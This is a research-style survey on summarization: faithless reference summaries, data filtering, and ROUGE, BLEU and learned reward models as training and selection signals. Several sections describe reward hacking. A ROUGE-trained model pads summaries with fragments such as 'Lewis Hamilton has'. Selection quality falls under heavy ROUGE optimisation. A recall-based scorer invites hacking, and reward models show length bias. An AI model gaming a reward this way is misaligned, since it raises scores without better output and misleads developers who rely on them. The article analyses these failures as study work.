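All three instruction-tuned models became less faithful on XSum when shown example references. At XSum's average rate, about three of five such references would be unfaithful. On CNN/DailyMail, where 84% of references are faithful, the largest instruction-tuned model's faithfulness barely changed.

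That model's coherence on XSum was already above the references' rating of 4.13, and the examples raised it further, so it probably picked up the polish of a BBC opening sentence from them. It also learned to add information that isn't in the article. The examples don't show which of their features the model should copy, so adding a politician's party looks as much a part of the style as writing one sentence. The two smaller instruction-tuned models also picked up the errors but gained little or no coherence.

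Even on XSum, the examples helped the GPT-3 model without instruction tuning. It had often failed to summarise when instructed to, and the five references demonstrated what to produce.

The team took its examples from articles of only 50 to 150 tokens (words or pieces of words) so that they would fit in the prompt. An article that short offers little support for a reference once its first sentence is removed, so these examples may have been worse than average. Another five might do less harm. The models date from 2022 or earlier, and a current model clearly told to use only facts from the article might lose less faithfulness.

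### Full BBC articles

XSum's articles are missing their first sentences, which caused a different failure when Goyal and colleagues were preparing to compare GPT-3 with BRIO. They gave BRIO complete BBC articles from 2022, as a real user would, and about 30% of its summaries were very poor. Its entire summary of an article about a delayed school campus in Omagh was "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus".

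That looks like a photo credit. BRIO had learned to write the sentence that came just before its input. When the opening sentence is restored to the input, the text just before it could well be a caption or a credit, although the team didn't test this explanation.

Goyal and colleagues repaired these cases by hand. They looked further down BRIO's list of probable summaries for a better one, and if they found none, they deleted the article's first sentence and tried again, which often produced factual errors. Readers chose GPT-3 almost three times as often as BRIO on these articles, even though they saw BRIO's repaired output. Its raw output would presumably have done worse.

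XSum's test set can't reveal this failure because its articles also lack their first sentences. BRIO's ROUGE-L of 41.0 on that set measures its performance on incomplete articles, which readers never see.

### Ignoring the examples with the highest loss

Kang and Hashimoto proposed a remedy called loss truncation. In a sample of 300 headlines from Gigaword, a news dataset, they found that 35% stated facts missing from the text. These headlines had an average log loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest, so high loss helped identify them.

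Their method first trains the model on all the data, because early losses carry little information. It then estimates a cut-off from the losses of the last 10,000 examples and ignores every example with a higher loss. For Gigaword, the team set the cut-off to ignore 60% of the examples. When generating a headline, they also drew many candidates and chose one at random from the most probable tenth.

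People rated the resulting headlines 3.79 on average for factual accuracy, compared with 3.51 for the ordinary model with beam search and 3.63 for the human headlines. The ratings cover the two changes together, so they don't show the effect of truncation alone. ROUGE-L hardly changed, at 23.2 points with truncation and 22.8 for the ordinary model. The team had expected this, since matching a reference's invented facts also raises ROUGE scores.

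Truncation helped less on XSum. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, seven annotators judged summaries of 50 articles. On average, they rated 37.4% of summaries factual for an ordinary model, 39.1% with truncation, and 46.5% with a more precise method. In that method, the DAE checker marks the unsupported words in each reference and training skips only those words, so the model still learns from the rest of the sentence.

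Flores and Cohan offer a reason for the weak result. After one pass through XSum, the average loss was 0.049 for references with an unsupported name, date or number and 0.043 for the others. The ratio was about 1.1, compared with 1.7 for Gigaword, and the two groups overlap too much for any cut-off to separate them. Unsupported names in XSum even had a somewhat lower loss than supported ones, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. This makes sense if many of the additions are well-known background, because a model trained on a wide range of text can predict which party a politician leads without the article.

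Both studies started from a BART model already trained on all of XSum's references, which may have made the remedy look less effective than it is.

### Removing and rewriting references

A developer can also clean the data before training. Flores and Cohan searched each reference for names, dates and numbers that did not appear in its article, and deleted either the sentence containing them or the whole example. They applied the same check to the trained models' summaries. The table also includes a variant of truncation that bases the cut-off on names, dates and numbers alone.

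| Model | CNN/DailyMail: flagged summaries | CNN/DailyMail: ROUGE-L | XSum: flagged summaries | XSum: ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, ordinary fine-tuning | 68.1% | 29.9 | 76.9% | 35.2 |
| BART, loss truncation | 58.8% | 29.0 | 72.6% | 36.4 |
| BART, truncation by names only | 61.3% | 29.7 | 75.5% | 34.5 |
| BART, bad sentences deleted | 32.0% | 34.5 | 70.0% | 34.9 |
| BART, bad examples deleted | 66.7% | 30.4 | 69.3% | 34.8 |
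| BRIO | 51.9% | 38.3 | 77.1% | 40.1 |

The percentages are too high to take literally. Zhang and colleagues' annotators rated 94% of BRIO's CNN/DailyMail summaries faithful, but the check flags more than half of them. Differences between models may still be informative.

Deleting sentences worked best on CNN/DailyMail, where references have several sentences and usually keep some of them. XSum references have only one sentence, so deleting it has the same effect as deleting the whole example. Both methods therefore removed the same 46% of the XSum data, and they did about equally well. Oddly, deleting whole examples barely helped on CNN/DailyMail, even though the remaining references had passed the check. Deleting sentences may have done better partly because models trained on shorter references write shorter summaries, which contain fewer names to flag. The results also come from a single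 run.

*Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* used a stricter filter. It scored every reference with three automatic checkers and removed any that fell in the bottom quarter on at least one, which kept 54% of CNN/DailyMail and 58% of XSum. Training BART on the filtered XSum data raised its average DAE score from 0.420 to 0.447 and lowered its ROUGE-2 from 21.8 to 21.5. Training on a random selection of the same size gave a ROUGE-2 of 20.3, so using cleaner references recovered most of the ROUGE-2 lost by training on less data.

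The gain in faithfulness is partly circular, because DAE, which measured it, had also helped pick the training data. No people rated the summaries. The ROUGE scores came from test examples that had passed the same filter. On the original test set, a filter that improved faithfulness could still lower ROUGE. *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (2021) reports that filtering XSum by names improved faithfulness in human ratings, but the filtered models did poorly on test examples whose references contain names missing from the article.

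Filtering also discards useful text along with the errors. *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024) argues that some datasets have so many unsupported references that filtering would be too drastic. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) compared filtering with rewriting on hospital records. Filtering lowered a measure of unsupported content from 36.8 to 18.4, but reduced coverage and fluency. Rewriting the unsupported parts of the references lowered it to 3.8.

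### Training on a hundred new summaries

In *ALIGNSUM*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) first trained BART on many automatically made examples, which were either single sentences copied from articles or summaries by LLaMA-2. They then trained it on a small set of good references, 100 summaries per dataset by human writers who were told to include the people, dates, events and results in each story. They used another 100 summaries by the same writers as the test references.

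| Model | ROUGE-1, CNN/DailyMail articles | ROUGE-1, XSum articles |
|---|---|---|
| BART, original references | 46.0 | 28.7 |
| BART, 100 new summaries | 46.6 | 40.2 |
| BART, full AlignSum training | 48.8 | 42.4 |
| GPT-3.5, plain prompt | 41.8 | 31.4 |
| GPT-3.5, prompt specifying length | 45.6 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3, prompt based on the writers' instructions | 49.7 | 44.4 |

A hundred summaries account for most of the gain on XSum, which is encouraging for a developer with a small budget. But the scores measure resemblance to summaries that people wrote under the same instructions as the training summaries. Part of what BART learned from them may simply be how long a summary should be. GPT-3.5 gained about 10 points on XSum without training, from a prompt that asked for a concise summary and specified the number of sentences and words.

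The main human evaluation also measured resemblance to the new references. Annotators counted the names, dates, events and results that each summary shared with its reference, and failed summaries of the wrong length. In a smaller test without references, three students rated 25 XSum summaries from 1 to 5. For consistency with the article, AlignSum's summaries averaged 3.72 and the original references 3.20. GPT-3's summaries averaged 3.60 with a plain prompt and 4.40 with the prompt based on the writers' instructions. The students didn't rate BART trained on the original references, so we don't know how much better readers would find the new version. Zhang and colleagues had left open whether fine-tuned models would do much better with good data, and these results make that plausible but don't prove it.

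### Choosing a system by its score

A model that was never trained on the references can still share their faults. Leaderboards rank systems by ROUGE, and developers often use it to choose a prompt or a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training). Both uses favour the candidates closest to the references, in content and in errors.

In Flores and Cohan's results for XSum, BRIO has the highest ROUGE-L of the six models and the largest share of flagged summaries. The model with the smallest share ranks fifth on ROUGE-L. On CNN/DailyMail, selecting a model by ROUGE would again favor BRIO over a model with far fewer flagged summaries.

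Choosing a checkpoint by its score against the references carries a similar risk. Later checkpoints have trained longer on the references, so a rising score can mean better summaries or closer imitation. A prompt search on XSum would probably keep Zhang and colleagues' five examples because they bring the output closer to the references' style, even though they lower faithfulness by 20 points. It would also favor prompts that happen to produce summaries of the references' length.

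ROUGE is more reliable for comparing models that have had similar exposure to the references and produce summaries of similar length. It can also detect a checkpoint that repeats itself or produces no text.

In *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) tested how often automatic scores choose the system that people prefer. They compared GPT-4 and two open models, FlanT5 and StableLM, on 100 articles each from CNN/DailyMail, XSum and Newsroom. Annotators ranked the summaries overall and for three narrower purposes, such as following important world events. This gave 36 comparisons, one for each pair of models on each dataset and each of the four rankings.

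| Method | Comparisons in which it chose the preferred system |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 78% |
| GPT-4, with the annotators' instructions | 78% |
| BERTScore | 56% |
| G-Eval | 44% |

This is a good result for ROUGE, in a setting where none of the systems was a specialist like BRIO. But the evidence is weaker than 36 independent comparisons would provide. ROUGE scores don't depend on the question, so there are only nine separate ROUGE results, one for each pair of models on each dataset. GPT-4 was also judging its own summaries in two of the three pairs. The 44% figure is below the 50% expected by chance, although the paper states that all four methods beat chance.

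On CNN/DailyMail, annotators preferred GPT-4's summaries to StableLM's overall, but preferred StableLM's when asked which best captured the main details, so no fixed score could have matched both judgments. A developer who knows what the summaries are for should ask judges which summary best serves that purpose.

Shaib and colleagues also found that 50 articles were usually enough to identify the winner, by ROUGE or by human vote. But if a metric such as ROUGE is biased, that winner can be the wrong system. For human votes, 50 articles are enough when the preference is clear, but some preferences are not. StableLM's overall win rate against FlanT5 on CNN/DailyMail was 54%, with a standard error of about 5 points over 100 articles, so that lead could be due to chance.

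### Selection in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use ROUGE to choose the best systems on these datasets. *BLooP* (2026), which tests a way to steer the word pairs a model writes, uses ROUGE and BARTScore to identify its best systems on CNN/DailyMail. Llama 3.1 comes first on ROUGE, but Gemma 2 comes first on BARTScore.

Other researchers keep the articles but drop the references. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) has a judge score CNN/DailyMail summaries from 0 to 5 for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness, using only the article and the summary. *References Matter* found in a preliminary search that about two-thirds of evaluations with LLM judges work without references. A developer who selects systems this way no longer favours those that imitate the highlights, but the choice then depends on the judge's biases, including any preference for longer summaries.

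## What happens when word overlap is the reward?

Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the reference summary one word at a time. Training on ROUGE itself is harder because ROUGE scores only complete summaries, not individual words. The score also changes in jumps as words change, so the usual method, gradient descent on it, doesn't work. Reinforcement learning avoids both problems by having the model write complete summaries and comparing their scores.

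Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used a simple version of this on CNN/DailyMail. For each training article $a$, their model writes one summary, $\hat y$, by taking the most probable word at every step, and another, $y^s$, by drawing words at random according to its probabilities. If $r$ is the ROUGE-L score against the reference, training lowers

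$$L_{\text{RL}} = \big(r(\hat y)-r(y^s)\big)\sum_t \log p(y^s_t\mid y^s_{<t},a).$$

Suppose the summary made of the most probable words scores 0.36 and the random one scores 0.41. The bracket is −0.05, so training lowers the loss by making every word of the random summary more probable. If the random summary had scored 0.31, training would have made all its words less probable. Every word of a summary gets the same weight, so a stray fragment in a high-scoring summary becomes more likely along with the good sentences.

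The team had two reasons to expect better summaries. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model always continues from the correct earlier words, but in use it continues from its own, so mistakes build up. The log loss also penalises a valid summary if its sentences are in a different order from the reference, and ROUGE penalises this less.

### Higher scores and broken sentences

Paulus and colleagues compared fine-tuning on references, training on the ROUGE-L reward alone, and a mixture of the two:

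$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma)L_{\text{ML}},$$

where $L_{\text{ML}}$ is the ordinary log loss. They set $\gamma$ to 0.9984, which looks as if it leaves almost no room for the log loss, but the factor also corrects for the different sizes of the two losses. Five crowd workers then rated each system's summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, without knowing which system had written which.

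| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on references | 38.3 | 14.8 | 35.5 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.2 | 15.8 | 39.1 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.9 | 15.8 | 36.9 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE alone raised ROUGE-L by 3.6 points and lowered readability by 2.6. Relevance also fell, even though shared words are supposed to indicate shared content.

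The most common fault was a run of short, cut-off sentences towards the end. One summary, about the racing driver Jenson Button missing a race, begins well but ends in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has", "In 11 races" and "And". Its ROUGE-1 is 50.0, compared with 41.6 for the fine-tuned model's summary of the same article.

The formula for F1 shows why this debris costs so little. Suppose a summary and its reference share $O$ words and have $L$ words between them, so that F1 is $2O/L$. Adding $k$ words, of which $m$ find a new match, raises F1 whenever

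$$\frac{2(O+m)}{L+k} > \frac{2O}{L}, \quad\text{that is, whenever}\quad \frac{m}{k} > \frac{F1}{2}.$$

Without its last 14 words, the Button summary has a ROUGE-1 of about 0.48, so extra words pay if more than 24% of them match. Five of the 14 do: "Lewis", "Hamilton", "race", "in" and "and". Adding them raises the score to about 0.51. (Small differences in how to count words explain why this isn't exactly the published 50.0.)

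The same rule holds for ROUGE-L, which uses the longest common subsequence instead of shared words, and for ROUGE-2, which uses word pairs. When the team tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence. ROUGE-2 scores were around 15 points, so extra text would raise the score even if only 8% of its word pairs matched. This could explain the padding.

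The mixture kept part of the gain in ROUGE without the damage to readability. It scored only about 0.3 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning in readability and relevance, which may be noise, but it was clearly far more readable than the model trained on ROUGE alone. The log loss presumably kept the model's text grammatical, because references contain few fragments like "Lewis Hamilton has".

*Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) also limited the reward's influence, by using reinforcement learning to select the article sentences that the system then rewrites. Optimizing the reward is therefore less likely to make the wording disjointed. On 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, crowd workers ranked the system above an earlier one for relevance and readability.

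### Selecting by ROUGE from 2,048 summaries

The 2017 result might reflect a weak model or unstable training more than a bad reward. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues removed both complications by using best-of-N with a 1.3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on Reddit users' own summaries. They sampled up to 2,048 summaries per post, used ROUGE and three reward models separately to select the best one, and had labelers judge the selections.

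With ROUGE, summary quality peaked after less optimisation and at a substantially lower level than with any of the reward models, then fell much faster. Selection only chose among summaries the model would have written anyway, so it couldn't have taught the model to write fragments. ROUGE must have scored worse summaries above better ones among the same candidates.

The peak is low partly because ROUGE measures overlap with the reference summary. The team's standard measure of quality was how often labelers preferred a summary to the reference. A copy of the reference would get the highest possible ROUGE score and, by definition, win half the time. A perfect search for ROUGE would therefore end at 50%, while a reward model can favour summaries that are better than the reference. This limits how high the curve can go, but it doesn't explain why quality fell.

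### Agreement on better summaries

The team also measured how often ROUGE and a labeler chose the same summary from a pair. The table covers Reddit posts only.

| Summaries from | ROUGE and a labeler | Length and a labeler | 6.7B reward model and a labeler | Two labelers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised model | 57.7% | 54.4% | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| 6.7B supervised model | 56.9% | 56.9% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
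| 6.7B model trained on human feedback | 49.9% | 55.8% | 62.3% | 60.4% |

On summaries from the model trained on human feedback, ROUGE did no better than random guessing. The standard error for this result is 2.1 points, so the drop from 56.9% is unlikely to be due to chance.

Some of the fall must come from harder comparisons, since agreement between labelers also dropped, from 70.8% to 60.4%. A rough correction is to assume that ROUGE's lead over chance stays the same share of the labelers' lead. On the larger supervised model, ROUGE led chance by 6.9 points and the labelers by 20.8, so the share is about a third. A third of the labelers' remaining 10.4 points would put ROUGE at about 53.5%, so harder comparisons would explain half of the seven-point fall. The other half is less certain because it is under two standard errors, and the labelers' 60.4% itself has a standard error of 5.9 points.

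The result suggests that once summaries are good, closeness to a Reddit user's own summary no longer helps predict which one people prefer. Over-optimising for ROUGE can't explain it, because this model was optimised against a reward model instead. The average scores fit this interpretation. Labelers preferred the feedback-trained models' summaries to the supervised models', but the feedback-trained models had slightly lower ROUGE scores when all the models wrote their most probable text. With more random sampling, the feedback-trained models scored higher than the supervised ones. For the supervised models, the amount of randomness affected ROUGE more than model size did.

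### What a correlation predicts

A simple model shows how much optimisation an agreement rate of 57.7% should support. Suppose that a metric's scores and a labeler's opinions of one model's summaries are jointly normal, which means that both follow bell curves and that a straight line relates one to the other, with correlation $r$. For two summaries drawn at random, the chance that the metric and the labeler choose the same one is

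$$\text{agreement} = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

A correlation of 0 gives 50% and a correlation of 1 gives 100%. On the summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model, ROUGE's 57.7% implies a correlation of about 0.24, and the larger reward model's 70.8% implies about 0.61.

If a summary scores $z$ standard deviations above average on the metric, the labeler's opinion of it will on average be $rz$ standard deviations above average. Choosing the best of $N$ summaries by the metric therefore raises the labeler's opinion by an average of $r\,m_N$ standard deviations, where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution.

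| N | Expected highest score, $m_N$ | Gain with ROUGE | Gain with the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.56 | 1.42 |
| 2,048 | 3.44 | 0.82 | 2.09 |

The gains are in standard deviations of one labeler's opinion. By this estimate, picking the best of eight summaries with the reward model yields a slightly larger gain than picking the best of 2,048 with ROUGE. Because a single labeler's opinion is partly noise, the reward model and ROUGE would both correlate more strongly with the opinion that labelers share, but the reward model's correlation would still be about two and a half times ROUGE's.

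The model therefore predicts the lower curve for ROUGE. It can't predict a decline, because $m_N$ keeps growing with $N$ and the gain is positive for any positive correlation. If quality really fell as $N$ grew, the relation between ROUGE and preference can't stay linear among the highest scores. Stiennon and colleagues write only that ROUGE "appears to peak", and some of the decline could be sampling error.

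The agreement test could hardly have revealed such a breakdown. Best-of-2,048 keeps only the highest-scoring of 2,048 summaries, and about one random pair in a thousand would include a summary scoring that high. A standard error of 1.3 points implies roughly 1,400 comparisons, so perhaps one or two included the kind of summary that heavy optimisation selects.

The study doesn't establish why the relation would stop holding. One plausible reason is that more shared words usually means an ordinary candidate covers the poster's main problem, but among candidates that already cover it, further matches may come from filler words, matching the reference's length, or details the reference shouldn't have included.

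### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

One result seems to contradict all this. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained language models to follow general instructions with BLEU as the only reward, and the models performed about as well as others trained with a reward model. BLEU, an overlap metric from machine translation, counts matching sequences of one to four words. If the response is shorter than the reference, BLEU also multiplies the score by a brevity penalty, $e^{1-\rho/c}$, where $c$ is the number of words in the response and $\rho$ is the number in the reference.

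The team first tested BLEU on about 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two chatbots. Strong language models wrote the references. With five references per prompt, BLEU scored the user's preferred answer higher 74.2% of the time. Always picking the longer answer matched the user's preference 65.1% of the time, and two reward models reached 76.7% and 77.6% (the paper's introduction gives the second as 75.6%). ROUGE-L and BERTScore did about as well as BLEU, and BLEU combined with a reward model did better than either alone.

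These percentages are not comparable with ROUGE's 57.7% on Reddit summaries. The two answers in Chatbot Arena come from different chatbots, which may differ greatly in quality, while both summaries in each Reddit pair came from a single model. The team also left out ties in Chatbot Arena. Even the length rule scores about 11 points higher there than on the Reddit pairs.

During training, the model wrote eight responses to each prompt. The algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes the above-average responses more probable. The group average serves as the baseline, as the most-probable-word summary did in the 2017 method. From a pool of 50,000 prompts, Chang and colleagues used the 5,000 on which the model had the lowest BLEU before training. People wrote about 45% of the references in the pool, and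 language models wrote the rest.

The table gives averages over four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini judging the answers. The third column shows models fine-tuned to imitate the same references, for as many training steps as the others.

| Starting model | Before training | Fine-tuned on references | BLEU reward | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 45.8 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 37.7 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
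| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 32.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

BLEU stayed within 2.4 points of the reward model and slightly beat it on Llama. Random rewards barely helped the larger Qwen model and harmed the smaller one, so the gains did come from BLEU. But fine-tuning on the same references did better than BLEU on both Qwen models and equally well on Llama. A developer who already has good references gains little here from turning them into a reward. (In the paper's main comparison, the fine-tuned models had only one pass through the data, which makes BLEU look better.)

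Two of the paper's authors also compared 120 pairs of answers from two versions of the larger Qwen model, one trained on BLEU and one on a reward model, without knowing which was which. One author rated the BLEU version's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. Both figures include ties, so equally good models would score above 50%. These results rule out a collapse like the one in 2017, but two judges and 120 pairs are too few to show that the models are equal. An automatic check of claims against web searches gave the BLEU version higher factuality scores on two of three question sets and nearly the same score on the third.

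### Why did overlap work this time?

Better references are the obvious explanation, and the agreement test supports it. With a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, BLEU agreed with users more than 72% of the time. With a single reference from a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, it agreed only 60.9% of the time, less often than the length rule. The training results are less clear. In a smaller experiment, Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 prompts at a time and varied the references and the difficulty of the prompts.

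| References | Prompts | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed human and model (Tulu 3 dataset) | Hardest | 45.3 |
| Five per prompt | Hardest | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | Hardest | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Hardest | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hardest | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Hardest | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hardest | 34.6 |
| Tulu 3 dataset | Random | 40.7 |
| Tulu 3 dataset | Medium | 38.8 |
| Tulu 3 dataset | Easiest | 33.4 |

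References from a small Llama model worked almost as well as Claude's, while those from Gemini, the highest-ranked of these models on Chatbot Arena, barely improved the model being trained. Gemini's references were probably too long. They averaged about 670 tokens, and the model in training could write at most 512, so even an answer that used all 512 would lose about 27% of its BLEU score to the brevity penalty. A good reference therefore has to resemble what the model can write, as well as being a good answer.

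Prompt difficulty mattered more than the choice among most of the references. Training on BLEU added 11 points on the hardest prompts but slightly lowered the score on the easiest, where the model's answers already overlapped most with the references. The hard prompts probably include many on which the untrained model doesn't attempt the task. In one of the paper's examples, a request for four headlines about renewable energy gets a programming exercise about baskets of fruit. Almost any overlap metric can distinguish an answer from a non-answer, just as ROUGE could distinguish a summary from the output of the weakest GPT-3 models. The reward model's results didn't depend on choosing prompts by overlap, since it did about as well on prompts chosen because it gave the untrained model's answers low scores.

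The tasks also differ from summarisation, which made up only about 2% of the 18,000 Chatbot Arena examples that the team sorted by task. Many instructions have a correct answer or a required format, and overlap can capture both. For a question about the world's population in 2000, the better response shares the figure 6.1 with the reference. Summary writers can choose which facts to include, so a good summary can have little overlap with the reference. But this freedom can't be the whole explanation, because BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and coding and did poorly on mathematics, where equivalent expressions can look different.

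Chang and colleagues may also have stopped before the damage began. They trained for one pass through 5,000 prompts, and they list training time among the factors they didn't fully explore. Their results contain one hint of an early peak. With BLEU as the reward, the larger Qwen model scored 45.3 after training on the 1,000 hardest prompts and 44.6 after training on 5,000. With the reward model, its score rose from 44.1 to 45.9. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the larger set includes easier prompts, on which BLEU helps less. Measuring human preference at many points in a much longer run would settle the question.

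The evidence best supports the hard-prompt explanation, with the added condition that references be of suitable length. If that explanation is right, the two bodies of work are compatible, because word overlap is a useful reward for getting a model to attempt the task but a poor one for choosing among competent attempts.

### ROUGE-trained summarisers since 2025

There is little direct evidence on current summarisers. In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarise groups of documents. One version's reward was the geometric mean of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. Another's measured how well the main topics of the summary matched those of the documents, as listed by a larger model. A third version combined the two rewards. All versions included a penalty for missing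 a target length, because summaries in early trials had grown to as much as five times that length.

| Training | Multi-News (news), ROUGE-1 | Multi-XScience (research papers), ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 25.1 |
| Fine-tuning on references | 43.2 | 33.6 |
| ROUGE reward | 41.4 | 35.2 |
| Topic reward | 39.6 | 30.5 |
| Topic and ROUGE rewards | 43.5 | 36.2 |

Training on ROUGE didn't reliably produce the highest ROUGE scores. On news, the ROUGE-trained model scored below the fine-tuned one on all three measures, and on research papers it scored higher only on ROUGE-1.

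GPT-4.1 then compared pairs of systems on 100 examples from each dataset, in both orders, giving 200 verdicts per pair on each dataset. On research papers, it preferred the untrained model to the fine-tuned one in 160 of the 200 verdicts, although the fine-tuned model's ROUGE-1 was 8.6 points higher. This may be partly because fine-tuned models produced long, repetitive output in just over 3% of cases.

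GPT-4.1 compared the other two reward-trained versions with the fine-tuned model, but not the version trained on ROUGE alone. On news, the topic reward alone won 121 of 200 comparisons and the combination won 149. On research papers, they won 173 and 169. Adding ROUGE to the topic reward therefore seems to have helped on news and made no difference on research papers. Two authors read 200 summaries and found none that simply repeated topic words, but no person rated the summaries' quality, and GPT-4.1 has the weaknesses of any LLM judge. These results suggest that ROUGE can be a harmless part of a reward that also controls length, but they don't show what readers would think of a current model trained on ROUGE alone.

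### Checking the metric on the optimised model

Optimisation changes the model's summaries, so a metric's agreement with human preferences before training may not hold afterwards. A developer should therefore draw new pairs of summaries from the optimised model, have people choose between them, and calculate how often the metric agrees with a person and how often two people agree with each other. If people still agree with one another but the metric's agreement with them has fallen to 50%, there is no basis for optimising against it further. If both rates have fallen, the summaries may simply have become hard to tell apart. With about 400 pairs, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 57% from 50%.

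Comparing pairs of summaries from one model can't reveal a fault they all share. If every summary ended in a fragment, ROUGE might still score the better of two higher. People should also compare the optimised model's summaries with the starting model's for the same articles. For best-of-N, the most informative comparison is between the highest-scoring candidate and one with a middling score, because random pairs almost never include the summaries the method selects.

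*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of drift can happen to a learned scorer. The policy compared two responses and wrote a critique explaining its choice, and a separate model scored the critique. The scorer's accuracy gradually fell as the policy trained when the team left the scorer fixed, but stayed high when they kept updating it on the policy's latest critiques. They measured accuracy against scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro rather than human judgments, and the task wasn't summarisation.

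The same study illustrates why accuracy on a fixed test isn't enough to choose which metric to optimise. The team scored each critique by comparing its main points with those in a human critique. When GPT-5-mini did the comparison, recall and F1 were both 86% accurate on 49 test critiques. The team chose F1 because recall tended to lead to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without improving. A likely reason is that recall doesn't penalise extra points, so a critique can score higher by listing more of them.

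When a learned scorer drifts, a developer can retrain it on newer outputs. ROUGE has no learned parameters to retrain, so the developer can only stop training the summarizer earlier, write references closer to what good summaries now look like, or change the reward.

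## Does a reward learned from human judgements avoid the problem?

A reward model does not penalise a good summary for differing from a reference. Böhm and colleagues trained one for CNN/DailyMail in 2019. According to Stiennon and colleagues, it learned from human ratings of about 2,500 summaries, and people preferred the summaries of a policy trained with it to those of a policy trained on ROUGE. Stiennon and colleagues' own 2020 study at OpenAI used far more human judgements and also tested what happens when a policy optimises such a reward too hard.

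### From choices to a reward

Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They took a model already fine-tuned on Reddit users' own summaries and added an output that gives a single number, the reward $r(a,y)$, for a post $a$ and a summary $y$. If a labeler preferred summary $y^+$ to summary $y^-$, training lowers

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(a,y^+) - r(a,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

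The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two rewards into a predicted probability that a labeler prefers the first summary. A gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 2 means 88%. If the reward model scores one summary a point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31 when the labeler agrees and 1.31 when the labeler doesn't. Only gaps affect the loss, so the team could set the zero point freely, and set it so that the reference summaries average 0.

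The policy starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, written $\pi_0$ below. For each summary it writes, it receives

$$R(a,y) = r(a,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid a)}{\pi_0(y\mid a)}.$$

The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's summaries, is the KL divergence, the same distance that the best-of-N formula gives. With the team's usual $\beta$ of 0.05, a summary loses 0.12 points if the policy is ten times as likely to write it as the starting model was. The final 6.7-billion-parameter policy ended at a KL of 14, so its summaries lost 0.7 points on average. The penalty discourages the policy from writing every summary the same way, and it keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on.

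The training algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimisation). It works like the reinforcement learning used with ROUGE, except that a second network estimates the expected reward to use as the baseline, and PPO limits how far a single update can change the policy. Each run used a million summaries, and the larger model took about 320 GPU-days.

### What the training achieved

Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. For the 6.7-billion-parameter policy, the figure was about 65%, even after adjusting for length. Labelers gave that policy's summaries the top mark of 7 in 45% of cases, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the users' summaries. Coverage improved more than the other qualities they rated.

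The policy also worked on news, although it was never trained on CNN/DailyMail reference summaries. Its summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles scored 5.25 out of 7, against 5.40 for a model of the same size fine-tuned on those references, and were little more than half as long as that model's. Lead-3 scored well above both, at 6.23.

Some of the advantage over supervised models may come from paying for better data rather than from learning a reward. The judgements took thousands of labeler hours, while the Reddit summaries came free with the posts. A fairer comparison would have used a model fine-tuned on summaries that the same labelers had spent the same time writing, but the team couldn't afford to collect them.

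### What the reward model had learned

The team tested its reward models on summaries that people or programs had altered. The larger model preferred the original summary about 97% of the time over a version that swapped the roles of the people in it. Such a swap can leave ROUGE-1 unchanged.

Other tests found odd preferences. In about 42% of cases, the larger model scored a post's title repeated twice above the title on its own. On posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, the smaller model usually scored the reference summary higher when "What should I do?" was added to the end. It probably learned this pattern from relationship forums, which supplied most of the training posts and where summaries often do end in a request for advice.

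The clearest bias was towards longer summaries. Labelers edited summaries to improve them, and other labelers chose between the two versions without knowing which was edited. The figures in the appendix table on the edited summaries differ slightly from those in the main text.

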